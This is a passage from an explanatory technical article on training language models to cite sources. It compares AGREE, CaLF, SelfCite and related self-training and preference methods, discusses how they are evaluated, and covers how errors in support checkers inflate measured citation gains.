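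BOND combines the forward and backward divergences. Sessa and colleagues tested it on summaries of news articles, with an NLI model as the scorer and n = 8, a setup fairly close to the grounding task. Combining the divergences raised the summaries' ranks about as much as using the backward divergence alone, while plain fine-tuning on the selected summaries raised them less. Training like AGREE's therefore probably misses part of the available gain, though the experiment didn't involve citations or questions.

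BOND can also repeat the process. If one round with n = 4 teaches the model to answer like the best of four samples, then the best of four samples from the new model is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original. In theory, a second round would therefore raise the win rate against the original model from 80% to 94%. This assumes that the first round imitated the selection perfectly and that the scorer's errors don't build up.

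### Earlier methods, and three that differ

Training a model on its own filtered outputs was well established before AGREE. STaR (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the known correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. RAFT (2023) selected the samples that a reward model ranked highest. ReST (2023) kept samples above a score threshold and raised the threshold over successive rounds. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a general name for these methods, and Meta used a version of it for Llama 2. AGREE's main change was the scorer, which needs neither a known correct answer nor human preferences.

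Majority voting also starts from several samples, but it keeps the most common final answer. That works for numbers, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions, where a program can count identical answers. It is hard to apply to paragraphs with citations, because two samples will rarely be identical. Voting also measures agreement among the samples rather than support from the passages, so four answers could all give Wadlow's correct height even if no passage supports it.

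Preference optimisation learns from pairs. Its usual form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same query and trains the model to increase

β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. AGREE's samples could supply such pairs: of the four invented answers scored earlier, B with 0.90 would be the better and C with 0.60 the worse. The rejected answer then becomes evidence about what to avoid. However, only the gap between the two matters, so training can succeed on paper while both answers become less likely.

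GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that uses every sample in the group. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and usually divides by the standard deviation. The four invented answers, A to D, score 0.72, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.675, with an average of about 0.72. Their weights are therefore about 0 for A, +1.6 for B, −1.1 for C and −0.4 for D. Training makes B more likely and C less likely and hardly changes A. The updated model then generates new answers, so the scorer is needed throughout training. GRPO also has a coverage problem, because if all four answers score zero, there are no differences to learn from.

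### The case for a model's own answers

People could write the training answers, or a stronger model could. There is an argument that a model's own answers are safer, even apart from their price. It has four premises:

1. An answer that the model sampled was already fairly probable for it, so learning to give that answer requires only a small change.
2. Small changes leave the model's other abilities intact.
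3. A model's own answers contain only facts that it already knows.
4. Teaching a model facts that it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more.

The first premise is sound. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani et al., 2025) compares two correct solutions to a small programming task. Mistral-7B assigns a log probability of −84.32 to the dataset's solution and −36.64 to its own, which makes its own about 10²⁰ times as likely. In AGREE, the premise applies to the wording of the answers but not to the marks that the checker adds.

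Gupta and colleagues also tested the second premise. Their method, S3FT, trains the model on its own answer when that answer agrees with the reference answer. Otherwise it uses the reference answer, rephrased by the model where possible. In one of their tasks, which resembles AGREE's, the model reads a passage and either answers a question from Natural Questions or recognises that the passage doesn't contain the answer. After training, they ran four general tests to see what the model had lost.

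| Training answers | Reading comprehension accuracy | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 64.6 |
| Reference answers | 60.0% | 58.8 |
| Reference answers rephrased by the model | 67.1% | 61.8 |
| S3FT: own correct answers where available | 67.1% | 62.1 |

Training on reference answers made the model worse even at the task it was being trained for. S3FT improved performance on that task and lowered scores on the general tests by 2.5 points, compared with 5.8 for training on reference answers. The second premise therefore holds in part, since smaller changes did less damage but still did some. Rephrased reference answers worked almost as well as the model's own, so familiar wording may matter more than where the content came from. The evidence comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and S3FT needs reference answers to decide which of the model's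 answers are correct, a filter that AGREE doesn't have.

More recently, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result with newer models in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*. They trained Qwen3-4B on questions alone, using one attempt per question and giving more weight to attempts that the original model rated highly or that contained uncertain words. Average accuracy on eleven reasoning tests rose from 61.6% to 70.5%, while fine-tuning on a much larger model's answers lowered it to 60.3%. Qwen3-8B gained only about two points. None of these experiments used retrieved passages.

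The third premise is the weakest, because a model can guess. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S where Benedict is located. The reference answer is Hubbard County, but the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. Training on one of those wouldn't teach the model an unfamiliar fact, but it would teach it a kind of mistake it already makes. The passages in AGREE create a second exception, because the model can take a date from a passage that it could never have recalled. The selected answer then contains a fact that was new to the model.

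Whether that matters depends on the fourth premise, which Gekhman and colleagues tested directly. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts, then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and once it had learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions. When they trained it on unknown facts alone, test accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point (usually after five to ten passes through the data) and 25.8% after 50 passes. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts from mixed data made almost no difference. AGREE trained Llama for four passes, which may therefore have been too few to do much harm, although the two training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

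*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found the same effect. For Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts. LoRA, the lower-compute form of fine-tuning that AGREE uses for Llama, gave little protection. A penalty for departing from the probabilities of an earlier version of the model reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points. (The paper calls this penalty "self-distillation", but it doesn't involve training on selected answers.) This result supports the general idea of staying close to the model's existing behaviour.

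These experiments asked questions without giving the model any passages, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) says is true of most work on the subject. A model given the passage might learn to read the date there instead of memorising it, so the new fact would do little damage. That seems plausible, but results from experiments without passages can't confirm it.

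Gekhman and colleagues also found that the most familiar facts weren't the best training material. A model trained only on facts it always got right scored 40.5% on the full test, compared with 43.6% for one trained on facts it sometimes got right. Similarly, most of the benefit of best-of-n selection has to come from queries that the model answers well only some of the time, because choosing among four answers changes little when all or none of them are well grounded.

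## What the experiments show, and how much selection contributes

In 2023 and 2024, Ye and colleagues tested their two trained models on five sets of questions. Training had used queries from Natural Questions (700 test questions) and StrategyQA (460), but not from ASQA (948), QAMPARI (1,000) or a private set of 580 customer-support questions. The passages for the customer-support questions came from customer-service documents instead of Wikipedia.

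The main comparison is with few-shot prompting, in which the untrained model also receives retrieved passages. The AGREE figures in the table are for a single attempt per question.

| Model and test set | Citation recall, few-shot prompting | Citation recall, AGREE | Correctness, few-shot prompting | Correctness, AGREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-bison, Natural Questions | 52.1 | 67.9 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
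| text-bison, StrategyQA | 13.6 | 33.4 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| text-bison, ASQA | 47.3 | 65.9 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| text-bison, QAMPARI | 22.7 | 60.1 | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| text-bison, customer support | 30.2 | 55.8 | no reference answers | no reference answers |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 42.8 | 50.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, StrategyQA | 20.6 | 25.5 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, ASQA | 38.2 | 50.2 | 35.2 | 35.7 |
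| Llama-2-13B, QAMPARI | 10.2 | 40.4 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, customer support | 30.6 | 50.6 | no reference answers | no reference answers |

Citation recall rose in all ten cases, by between 5 and 37 points. The same checker chose the training answers and computed these scores, so the real gains are probably somewhat smaller. On StrategyQA, even the better model supported only a third of its sentences. Those questions often need facts that a single search doesn't find, such as Robert Wadlow's height.

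Training also partly made up for differences in model size. On QAMPARI, the trained Llama-2-13B had a recall of 40.4, compared with 15.1 for the prompted 70-billion-parameter version and 20.5 for ChatGPT. On ASQA, the two larger models still scored higher, at 62.9 and 73.6.

Correctness barely changed, as one would expect when the prompted and trained models depend on the same passages. The exception is Llama on QAMPARI, where correctness fell from 21.0 to 17.1. This may be because QAMPARI questions require long lists, while the training examples are short paragraphs that AGREE selects without regard to completeness. However, text-bison went through the same training without any such drop. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports a similar drop for a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ASQA. Preference optimisation towards better-supported answers raised the share of supported sentences from 87.1% to 94.6%,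 while correctness fell from 45.5 to 41.8.

### Searching again for unsupported sentences

The trained model lists its own unsupported sentences, and Ye and colleagues use this list to improve the answer while the model is in use. They call the procedure test-time adaptation, although the model's weights don't change. It works as follows:

1. The retriever finds passages for the question. The model writes an answer with citations and a list of unsupported sentences.
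2. The program keeps the passages that the answer cites.
3. If the list contains any sentences, the program searches the collection again, using those sentences as the search text. If the list is empty, it searches with the original question for further passages.
4. The kept passages go back into the model's input, and passages that the model hasn't yet seen fill the remaining places. The model then writes a new answer from scratch, because Ye and colleagues found that this read better than editing the old one.

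They allowed four answers per question. When asked where the world's largest recorded wave occurred, text-bison first named Lituya Bay in Alaska, but had no passage to cite for the claim that this wave was the largest. A search using the unsupported sentence found an article on tsunamis that describes the 1958 wave, 524 metres high, as the highest ever recorded. The final answer cites it. (If the first guess had been wrong, the program would have searched for evidence of a wrong answer, which seems a real weakness of the approach.)

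The program can also find missing facts even when every sentence already has a citation. When asked who played the Weasley brothers in the Harry Potter films, the model first named only the twins James and Oliver Phelps. A second search with the same question found Chris Rankin, who played Percy.

The extra searches generally helped Llama more than text-bison. Llama's citation recall rose from 50.5 to 62.0 on Natural Questions, from 50.2 to 64.0 on ASQA and from 40.4 to 51.4 on QAMPARI, while text-bison's rose by 2.2, 7.3 and 2.8 points. On the customer-support set, text-bison gained 1.4 points and Llama did not improve. Correctness rose by 3.1 points for both models on Natural Questions and by 3.7 points for Llama on ASQA. Searching again improved correctness when the training hadn't, probably because new passages can supply missing facts.

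A single AGREE answer takes the language model about 1,210 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the four rounds take 4,840. Few-shot prompting takes 2,800 because the worked examples make the input longer. Training therefore cuts the tokens needed for a single answer by more than half, but the full four-round procedure uses about 70% more tokens than few-shot prompting.

Ye and colleagues didn't compare this procedure with four rounds of search that always use the original question, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the list of unsupported sentences and how much from reading more passages.

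### Fewer datasets, and a stronger teacher

The gains on ASQA, QAMPARI and the customer-support set show that the training also helps with unfamiliar questions, and even with documents of a different kind. How much it helps depends on the training queries. When Ye and colleagues trained text-bison on Natural Questions alone, its recall on Natural Questions was 62.3, compared with 67.9 when they trained it on all three datasets. The difference was much larger on QAMPARI (43.7 against 60.1) and on customer support (40.5 against 55.8). Llama showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The obvious explanation is that queries from one dataset are less varied, but there were also fewer of them (2,500 rather than 4,500), so the amount of training data may also have played a part.

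In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained Llama on the answers selected from text-bison's samples instead of its own.

| Test set | Llama's recall, trained on its own answers | Llama's recall, trained on text-bison's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.5 | 59.1 |
| StrategyQA | 25.5 | 30.5 |
| ASQA | 50.2 | 58.5 |
| QAMPARI | 40.4 | 52.5 |
| Customer support | 50.6 | 48.1 |

Correctness changed by less than one point on each of the four sets that measure it. Llama did better on four of the five sets even though it had to learn less familiar wording, which counts against the argument that a model learns best from its own answers. It didn't catch up with its teacher, whose recall on ASQA was 65.9. Using a model's own answers does have a practical advantage, because the owner of a stronger model may restrict how others use its output.

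### What a gain in citation recall consists of

With one citation per sentence, citation recall is the product of two shares:

citation recall = s × c

where s is the share of sentences that some retrieved passage supports, and c is the share of those sentences whose citation points to a supporting passage. Selecting the best of four answers mainly raises s, because it favours answers whose wording stays close to the passages. The marks that the checker adds to the training text mainly raise c.

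Suppose a prompted model has s = 0.65 and c = 0.80. Its recall is 0.52, about what text-bison scored on Natural Questions. If training raised c to 1 without changing the wording, recall would rise to 0.65, close to AGREE's 67.9. These values of s and c are invented, but the results don't rule them out.

The errors that Ye and colleagues describe suggest that both factors matter. Prompted models made two kinds of citation error. They sometimes put the citation after the full stop, against the instructions, and they cited passages that were on the right topic but didn't support the sentence. The models also made one kind of wording error, which was adding information that was in none of the passages.

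An experiment in *Learning to generate answers with citations via factual consistency models* shows how much citations alone can change the score. On ASQA, a trained model had a recall of 84.1 and a citation precision of 83.8. When the researchers left its sentences unchanged but pointed every citation to the first passage, recall fell to 49.0. When they made every sentence cite all the passages, recall was 75.6 and citation precision fell to 36.4.

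For current models, s may already be high. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports that 87.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's sentences are supported before any training, when checked against all the passages together. Selection can therefore add at most about 13 points on that dataset, whereas a model from 2023 may have had more room to improve.

Some later training methods score the form of citations separately from their support. *DR Tulu* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that does research with sources, has one reward for citing sources that exist. Other scores measure whether the cited text supports each claim and is relevant to it. AGREE's evaluation does not score form and support separately, and it also lacks three other comparisons that could have separated the two effects.

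Ye and colleagues could have trained a second model on one of the four answers to each query, chosen at random, with the checker's marks added as usual. That model would have learned the format and placement of citations equally well, so any advantage AGREE had over it would have been the effect of selection.

The experiments always used n = 4 sampled answers, so they don't test the effect of varying n. If selection matters, training on the best of 16 answers should give better results than training on the best of two, at least until the checker's errors outweigh the benefit of choosing from more answers.

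Two of the baselines add citations after the answer is written, but the model writes that answer from memory, without seeing any passages. One baseline then cites the most relevant passage it can find, and the other uses the checker to choose the citation. On Natural Questions with text-bison, their recall was 29.7 and 31.5 respectively. These results show, unsurprisingly, that answers from memory are hard to match with sources. A fairer test would have let the untrained model read the passages before answering and then used the checker to add citations.

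Ye and colleagues had already scored all 18,000 sampled answers, but they report neither the average score of all the answers nor the average of the 4,500 selected ones. Comparing the two would have shown how much selection improved the training data.

The experiment with text-bison's answers is a partial substitute. Llama learned the same format in both cases, with marks from the same checker, and only the answers differed. Recall on ASQA was 8.3 points higher with the stronger model's answers, so the content of the answers matters. But answers from two models probably differ more than four samples from one model do, and in ways other than how well they are supported.

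### Filtered answers in CaLF

*Learning to generate answers with citations via factual consistency models* describes CaLF, a related method developed at Amazon in 2024, in which the support checker is called a "factual consistency model". CaLF needs more supervision than AGREE. In the main experiments, it starts with four example answers with citations and 1,000 questions, each with a list of facts expected in the answer.

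The model samples varied answers with citations. To add more variety, the program also makes copies with some citations replaced by others. It keeps an answer only if its citation recall, citation precision and share of the expected facts all exceed a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.9 and drops in steps of 0.1 if fewer than three answers pass. Several answers to one question can pass. The model then learns from the four examples and the surviving answers, and the process repeats.

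CaLF also changes how the model learns from each answer. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight. CaLF instead minimises

−(1/T) × [w₁ log p(y₁) + … + w_T log p(y_T)]

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, p(yₜ) is the probability that the model gives to token yₜ, and wₜ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on how much the token contributed to the checker's verdict. This contribution is the token's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a result fairly among everything that helped to produce it. In the sentence "Galen was played by Wright King", the actor's name gets a high weight and "was" a low one. Citations always get a weight of 1.

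The results below are citation F1 scores, which combine citation recall and precision and are high only when both are high. AlignScore filters the training data, but a different checker computes these scores, so the evaluation is more independent than AGREE's.

| Model and test set | Prompting | Fine-tuning on the four examples | CaLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ASQA | 49.9 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B, ASQA | 22.3 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
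| MistralOrca-7B, ASQA | 55.6 | 62.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, ELI5 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 66.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B, ELI5 | 19.5 | 49.9 | 66.0 |
| MistralOrca-7B, ELI5 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 73.1 |

Four examples can show a model what a cited answer looks like, though they can't teach it much about the world. For Mistral-Instruct on ASQA, they account for 44 of the 54 points gained over prompting. Across all six rows, the average gain is 34.1 points, of which the examples account for a little over half and the rest of CaLF for 15.5. A comparison between a trained model and a prompted one can therefore include a large effect from learning the format, and AGREE offers only this kind of comparison.

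Another CaLF experiment, using MistralOrca, added the method's two components one at a time. On ASQA, training on the filtered answers raised citation recall by 18.3 points, from 57.5 to 75.8, and the token weights raised it to 84.1. On ELI5, the filtered answers added only 4.2 points, from 57.3 to 61.5, and the weights added another 10.6. Human raters also assessed citations in 30 answers from each of three datasets. Based on their ratings, citation F1 averaged 91.5 for the full method and 72.7 for fine-tuning on the four examples.

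The 18.3-point difference comes closer to measuring the effect of selection than any result in AGREE, but it still combines the effects of two changes. The model received many more training examples, and those examples had passed a filter. Training on the same number of unfiltered answers would have separated the two effects.

One CaLF experiment did without lists of expected facts, which makes it a better guide to training on queries alone. The dataset, Hagrid, has no such lists, so the filter used only citation recall and precision. MistralOrca trained this way reached a citation F1 of 80.0 on ASQA, which it hadn't trained on, compared with 79.5 after training on ELI5 with the lists. Correctness on ASQA was slightly lower without them, at 38.6 against 40.0. Ordinary fine-tuning on 335 Hagrid answers, written by GPT-4 and approved by human annotators, gave a citation F1 of only 51.3. Filtering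 the model's own answers therefore worked much better there than fine-tuning on a few hundred finished ones, though it also had the help of token weights and four cited examples.

### How much there was to choose from

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) directly measured the effect of selection on the training data. The study used ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs each contract with the same 17 statements. For each pair, annotators recorded whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and marked the relevant text as evidence. The researchers used only the verdicts for training and kept the marked evidence for evaluation.

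They trained Qwen3.5-9B, which generated answers consisting of a verdict, a short explanation and quotations from the contract. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, generated more answers. The program discarded every answer with the wrong verdict and ranked the rest by a grounding score, which is simpler than AGREE's. It gives full credit for quotations that match the contract exactly and less for approximate matches, but doesn't test whether the quotations support the verdict.

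Because the human evidence was available for comparison, the researchers could calculate how well each method of selection had done:

| How the program chose the training answer | Agreement with human evidence (F1) |
|---|---|
| First answer with the right verdict | 0.675 |
| Highest grounding score, ties going to the model in training | 0.694 |
| Highest grounding score, ties left in loading order | 0.707 |
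| Best possible choice, using the human evidence | 0.726 |

The selection method used for training gained 0.019 out of a possible 0.051. Even perfect selection would have improved the training data only modestly, because the available answers were so alike. The grounding score determined the choice in only 21.8% of cases. In 70.6% the best answers tied, usually because all their quotations were exact, and in the remaining 7.6% only one answer was left. Where the score determined the choice, the larger model's answer scored highest 76.2% of the time, so part of the benefit came from learning from a stronger model.

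AGREE probably had more answers to choose from than the contract procedure, which took one answer from each of two models and sampled more only from a model whose first answer had the wrong verdict. By the researchers' counts, both models got the verdict right on the first try in about 5,300 of the 6,938 cases, which left two answers to choose between. AGREE always had four answers, and their scores rarely tie.

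Nayakanti and colleagues then compared the model trained on the selected answers with one trained only on the bare verdicts.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Agreement with human evidence (F1) | Cases where every quotation is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Selected answers with quotations | 0.797 | 0.556 | 70.1% |
| Bare verdicts | 0.896 | 0.564 | 72.9% |

The model trained only on verdicts, without quotations, still quoted evidence at least as well when asked to. The difference of 0.009 in F1 is well within the margin of error. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that the untrained model could already find evidence, and that better verdicts brought more of it out. Their counts support this only in part. The model trained on verdicts gave quotations in 93.4% of the evaluated cases, fewer than the untrained model's 96.5%. In cases where all three models had given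 a quotation that the program could find, it also agreed better with the human evidence than the untrained model did (0.590 against 0.510). Its choice of quotations had therefore improved too, but the study doesn't establish in what way.

This result suggests that AGREE's gain in grounding after training may not come from the grounding score, but it doesn't show that selection is useless. Both training methods in the study relied on human verdicts, which unlabelled queries don't have. About a fifth of the selected answers came from the larger model, and the study covers one dataset with one training run per method. It also has no model trained on randomly chosen answers with the right verdict, so we can't tell whether the small gain in the training data carried over to the finished model.

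### Controls from other tasks

*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) makes the missing comparison for another kind of training, in which a model learns to reason before it recommends an item. A teacher model wrote five pieces of reasoning for each training example, and the researchers compared ways of choosing one. Choosing at random did no better than generating a single piece, while choosing the highest-scoring one raised the ranking score by 27.1% over random choice. Taking the first piece with a positive score didn't help, because 94% of the pieces had a positive score. Using such a low threshold is nearly the same as choosing at random, which is a reason to prefer AGREE's ranking.

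*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) varied the number of samples and the strictness of the filter for Qwen3-4B, which checked its own answers in mathematics, science and programming. More samples and stricter checking generally gave better results. On two sets of programming problems, training on unfiltered answers lowered the model's performance, while training on filtered answers improved it.

Other results suggest that selection contributes little. In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), an image-generating model learned from its own corrections. Its score rose from 13.45 to 39.37 with a test that accepted or rejected each corrected image, and to 37.94 without the test, so checking the images contributed about 1.4 points of the 26-point gain. This was a single run, and the version without the test was ahead at some earlier stages of training.

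The quality of the filter may explain some of the disagreement. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) changed the filter but kept the training method fixed when training on code, and attributed the difference in results to the filter's precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct). The unfiltered answers also matter, because even a perfect filter can add little if most of them are already good enough to learn from.

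Researchers can also test what the format contributes without changing which answers the model learns from. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to state whether supplied information had changed their answer. In a control experiment, they gave each training answer the statement from another, randomly chosen example. The model learned the format but received no useful signal, and its accuracy stayed at chance, 0.50. With the right statements, Qwen3-8B reached 0.86. The format alone did not raise accuracy in that task, but the accuracy measure is designed so that a model that always says yes, or always no, scores 0.50. Citation recall has no such safeguard, so a model can gain many points merely by starting to put its citations in the right form.

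*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the experiment that AGREE lacks. It started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that earlier researchers had trained to write cited answers, so the model had little left to learn about the format. For each statement, *SelfCite* sampled ten sets of citations and kept the best, leaving the statement unchanged. It scored the sets using the model's own probabilities instead of an outside checker. Fine-tuning on the selected citations raised citation F1 from 64.1 to 68.4 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one document.

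The selection rule also mattered. When Chuang and colleagues applied each rule at inference to the same sampled citations, choosing the most probable set gave an F1 of 63.4, slightly worse than no selection. Choosing the longest set gave 65.1, and choosing by their own score gave 68.8. On average, only about five of the ten samples were distinct, so there were often few options to choose from.

SelfCite's gain of 4.3 points is much smaller than the 12 to 19 points that AGREE gained over prompting on ASQA, but it is probably a better indication of what selection adds once a model can cite. It doesn't apply directly to AGREE, because SelfCite selected citations, while AGREE selects whole answers, whose wording can also improve. Selection could therefore help AGREE more, but it could also raise the score in more ways that don't improve the answer.

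## Who judges support: an outside checker or the model itself

AGREE and CaLF use a separate checker to choose what the model learns from, while SelfCite uses the model's own probabilities. Either way, the accuracy of the scores limits how good the chosen answers can be, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high.

### What the maximum does to errors

Suppose four answers to a query each have a true support score of 0.70, and the checker's scores differ from it by normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the four scores will be, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.80. The answer with that score is selected only because the checker overrated it, since its true support is still 0.70.

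Usually the answers differ in quality as well. Let q be the standard deviation of real support among the answers and e the standard deviation of the checker's errors. The winner's score then exceeds the average by about 1.03 × √(q² + e²), and the share of this excess that reflects better support is

q² / (q² + e²)

The table applies this to four answers with an average real support of 0.70 and e = 0.10.

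| Real differences between answers (q) | Winner's average score | Winner's average real support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The score rises by at least 0.10 in every row, even where selection cannot improve the answers. Comparing the average score of AGREE's 4,500 selected answers with the average for all 18,000 would therefore overstate how much selection improved the training data, unless a second checker rescored the selected answers.

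The checker's errors do this kind of damage when they differ from one answer to the next. If it scores all four answers 0.1 too low because their topic is unfamiliar, the ranking stays the same. AGREE is a possible exception, because the lower scores might put some sentences below the citation threshold, which could change the winner.

### How accurate checkers are now

The usual test of support checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

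Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published average in mid-November 2026 was 79.45%. Their own system, which they sell, reached 79.51%, a difference too small to matter. Progress has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, at 77.6%, and *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) gives 77.4% for one of the two best checkers of that time. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, all the leading systems score about 60%, perhaps because people also struggle to agree on those claims.

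An average can hide very different error rates. Hobbs and Hinson ran two commercial checkers on all 29,320 test claims. Each accepted nearly 90% of the supported claims but also about a third of the unsupported ones. To see how this affects selection, suppose that each answer is a single claim and that 40% of the model's samples are supported. The first checker's rates apply, so 89.1% of the supported samples and 33.4% of the unsupported ones are accepted. The program picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all of them if the checker accepts none.

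| | One sample | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts the chosen answer | 56% | 96% | over 99% |
| Chosen answer is supported | 40% | 62% | 64% |
| Chosen answer is supported, with a perfect checker | 40% | 87% | over 99% |

The second row can't rise above 64%, because that is the share of accepted answers that are supported. More samples only make it more likely that the checker accepts at least one answer. A stricter checker such as GauntletScore would raise the limit to about 71%, because it accepts only 22.8% of unsupported claims, though it also accepts fewer supported ones (81.9%). That strictness is useful for choosing training data, since wrongly rejecting an answer wastes one sample, which is less harmful than training the model on an unsupported answer.

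The example assumes that the checker's errors on different samples are independent, and it uses yes-or-no verdicts. AGREE's decimal scores should do somewhat better, because a very confident checker is more often right. When both commercial checkers were confident that a claim was supported, which happened for a fifth of the claims, they were right 98.7% of the time. (That is a little less impressive than it looks, since 78% of all the claims were supported.)

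Checkers make some kinds of error more than others, and choosing the response a checker scores highest can favor responses that it wrongly accepts. One such error is accepting a text that is mostly right but has a wrong detail. In one dataset, the claims are whole news summaries, 57 of them unsupported. The better of the two commercial checkers caught only 21 of these, while GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time. The errors that GauntletScore caught and the commercial checker missed were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or a writer whom the article never names. AGREE also checks sentence by sentence, but it could still miss one wrong detail in a long sentence that contains five.

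Checkers also rely too much on words shared between the claim and the source. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appear in the source. For high-overlap claims in summaries and long answers, the five checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported ones. For low-overlap claims, the checkers often rejected supported ones. Such a checker favors answers that copy the passages, whether or not they are better supported.

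Two checkers with the same accuracy may flag different claims. On five of fourteen datasets, the two best checkers in Godbole and Jia's study agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them called unsupported. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while the other checker's rates were nearly the reverse. Training a model on one checker's choices would therefore use a noticeably different set of answers than training on the other's, and nobody could predict this from the leaderboard.

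### Training and testing with the same checker

If a model learns from answers that a checker overrates, and the same checker then grades the model, the checker's errors show up as improvement. *Learning to generate answers with citations via factual consistency models*, which introduced CaLF, shows the size of this effect in a small experiment. The researchers trained with each of four checkers and measured citation F1 on ASQA, always using the checker from Gao and colleagues' evaluation. They used each checker's score on the summarisation part of the *TRUE* benchmark as an independent measure of its quality.

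| Checker used in training | Score on the independent benchmark | Citation F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based checker | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| The evaluation's own checker | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| Newer T5-based checker | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Among the other three checkers, a higher benchmark score goes with a higher F1. A straight line between the two nearest ones would give the evaluation's own checker an F1 of about 73.4. Its actual F1 was 81.9, roughly 8 points higher. The researchers attribute this gap to the checker's biases leaking into the evaluation.

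It might instead be a better judge of citations than its benchmark score suggests, since that score comes from summaries. Human ratings of all four trained models would have settled the question, but the paper reports them only for the main version of CaLF, which used AlignScore. The comparison also used only 32 selected training examples and left out CaLF's token weights. The direction of the effect is believable, but the 8-point difference is a rough estimate.

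AGREE uses the same checker for selection and evaluation, which this experiment gives reason to avoid. The trained model can score higher by writing the kinds of sentence that the checker overrates and by citing the passages the checker would have cited, even where a reader would choose others.

CaLF selects answers differently from AGREE and repeats the process, so subtracting 8 points from AGREE's results would be too crude. When Gao and colleagues used this same checker to select the best of four ChatGPT answers, the gain according to human raters was about half of the measured gain on ASQA and nearly nine-tenths of it on ELI5. If AGREE's gains shrank in those proportions, text-bison's 18.6-point gain on ASQA would fall to somewhere between 10 and 16 points, which is still large. Llama's gain of 4.9 points on StrategyQA is small enough that the choice of checker might account for most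 of it.

The remedy is to grade with a different checker, as in CaLF's main experiments. Human raters in those experiments gave a citation F1 of 93.7 on ASQA, compared with 81.5 from the automatic checker, though on only 30 answers.

### SelfCite and the model's own probabilities

SelfCite tests a citation without an outside checker, by changing the model's input and measuring how likely the model is to write the same statement. Chuang and colleagues start from two quantities, defined in terms of the statement r, the whole source text C and the sentences E that r cites.

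- The probability drop, log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E), is large if the model needs the cited sentences to write the statement.
- The probability hold, log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), is high if the cited sentences are enough by themselves.

In the sum of the two, log p(r | C) cancels out, which leaves the reward

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

For example, the statement that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out might rest on two sentences in the source, one giving his date of birth and the other the release date. With invented numbers, the log probability of the statement is −3 given the whole source, −4 given only these two sentences and −12 given everything except them. The drop is 9 and the hold is −1, so the reward is their sum, 8. If the statement cites only the date of birth, its log probability might be −9 given that sentence alone and −10 given the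 rest of the source, for a reward of 1. SelfCite's reward therefore favors citing both sentences. AGREE can't cite both because it allows only one passage for each sentence of the answer.

The reward hardly penalises unnecessary citations. Citing an irrelevant third sentence would barely change either log probability, so the reward would stay near 8. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude sets of citations longer than 384 tokens, unless they consist of a single sentence. The reward also works poorly for statements that the model has memorised. If the model can write Robert Wadlow's height without any source, removing a passage that states it barely changes the statement's log probability, and a correct citation gets almost no reward.

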